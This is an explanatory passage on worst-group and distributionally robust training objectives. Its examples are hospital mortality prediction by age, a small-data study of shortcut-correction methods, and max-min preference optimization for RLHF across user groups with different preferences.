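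Part of the problem is that DRO treats the group with the highest loss as the worst, and loss depends partly on the death rate. About 4.1% of the oldest patients died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted only each group's death rate would have an average loss of about 0.17 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. DRO therefore concentrates on the oldest patients because more of them die. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the death rate, much like the calibration constants of Słowik and Bottou. This version of DRO reduced performance for younger patients the least, but it did not beat ERM either.

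The results by age also suggest two causes of poor performance. The AUC was lowest, at 0.73, among both the youngest and the oldest patients. The youngest group has 24,638 patients but only about 170 deaths, so there is little to learn from. The oldest group has more than 1,400 deaths, so scarcity is unlikely to be the main problem. More plausibly, the records available at admission do not contain enough information to predict who will die. Data from more patients would help with the youngest group, and more informative measurements would help with the oldest. Reweighting the existing data provides neither, and Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend collecting more data or reducing the noise.

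The test may have missed some real gains. Only about 160 Black patients died, and a quarter of them were in the test set, so the 95% interval for that group's AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.87. Pfohl and colleagues also note that they used flexible models and large datasets, and that DRO might be more useful with simpler models or more extreme imbalance. They conclude that these alternatives are unlikely to be fairer than ERM, but do not claim that ERM is fair.

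### Eight examples per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested extreme imbalance. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that held for 98% of one or both classes. Each small group had eight training images and two validation images. They trained a network with ERM and then tried to correct it.

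Two of the methods came from research on explaining models' decisions. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a network's features that represents the shortcut and penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network's prediction changes, asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too, and adds the altered images to the training data if it has not. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with true group labels supplied to the methods that need them.

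| | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, few blond men | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue, two hospitals | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

Group DRO more than doubled ERM's average, so it still removes some shortcuts when data are scarce. On blond hair, however, it gained only 2.4 points. There were only eight photographs of blond men, and giving them a hundred times the weight adds no new examples. With the 1,387 blond men in the full CelebA dataset, group DRO had reached 87% to 89%, though with a larger, pre-trained network. DFR did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images.

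CFKD had advantages that make its lead less impressive. It adds new images of the small groups, and its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on unbiased data. Bender also helped develop the method. Group DRO was used to repair a biased network instead of training one from scratch, and DFR had to reuse images the network had mostly memorised. The comparison is good evidence that new examples help, but it does not rank the objectives fairly.

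Delzer and Bender describe model selection with only two validation images per group as inherently unreliable. If one model's true accuracy on a group is 90% and another's is 60%, the better one scores higher on the two images only 55% of the time. They also tried to infer the groups by clustering explanations of the network's decisions. This gave usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and in one of those five, 20% of the images assigned to a small group belonged there.

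Standard benchmarks have hundreds of examples in most groups, so they can make a method look safer than it is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* showed this with a shifted CelebA test.

One response is to optimise the composition of the data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how the groups' shares of the training set affect performance, and still describes resampling as a simple and effective baseline. The success of subsampling suggests that extra examples of the largest groups often do little for the smallest one, so additional data has to cover the people or conditions that the model fails on.

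### Preferences of several groups

Worst-group objectives have also reached the training of language models, where the groups are people who want different answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

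Further training then makes the language model produce answers with high scores. The usual method fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that this can't serve groups whose preferences diverge. Suppose group A is 80% of users, group B is 20%, and their true rewards for three answers to the same question are these:

| Answer | Reward for A | Reward for B |
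|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Long | 0 | 2 |

By the formula, 88% of A and 12% of B prefer the short answer to the long one, which comes to 73% of all users. A single reward model can learn only the overall 73%, which is wrong for both groups, and more comparisons from the same population will not correct it. Users also prefer the short answer to the medium one, by 53% to 47%, so the short answer gets the highest score. The language model therefore learns to give short answers, which are worth 2 to A and 0 to B.

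A separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ solves only half of the problem, because there is still one language model $\pi$ to train. *MaxMin-RLHF* borrows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory and maximises the reward of the least satisfied group:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the penalty is small, the best choice in the example is the medium answer, which is worth 1.5 to each group. In tests with language models of up to seven billion parameters, the method improved win rates over conventional RLHF by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making results worse for the majority.

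*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If $y^+$ is the answer that a person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-)\sim P_g}\left[ -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

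where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. This is group DRO with a loss for preferences, and it covers groups that are hard to learn as well as groups with few comparisons. On survey data about opinions in different countries, it improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the imbalance in losses between groups.

Both objectives share difficulties with the classification methods. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 2 to all of B's rewards would leave every predicted choice the same. But the short answer would then be worth 2 to each group and the medium one 1.5 to A and 3.5 to B, so the max-min rule would switch to the short answer. Someone therefore has to choose a common scale for the groups' rewards, which the comparisons don't determine.

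Using losses avoids that problem but brings back the one from the patient records. If a group's members are evenly divided about every pair of answers, its average loss can't fall below 0.69, while a group in which 88% agree can reach 0.37. The worst-case objective then concentrates on the divided group, where training can't lower the loss, and may neglect a smaller group with clear preferences that the model could have learned. The group robust paper also describes a compromise between the worst-case objective and the average that keeps some weight on every group.
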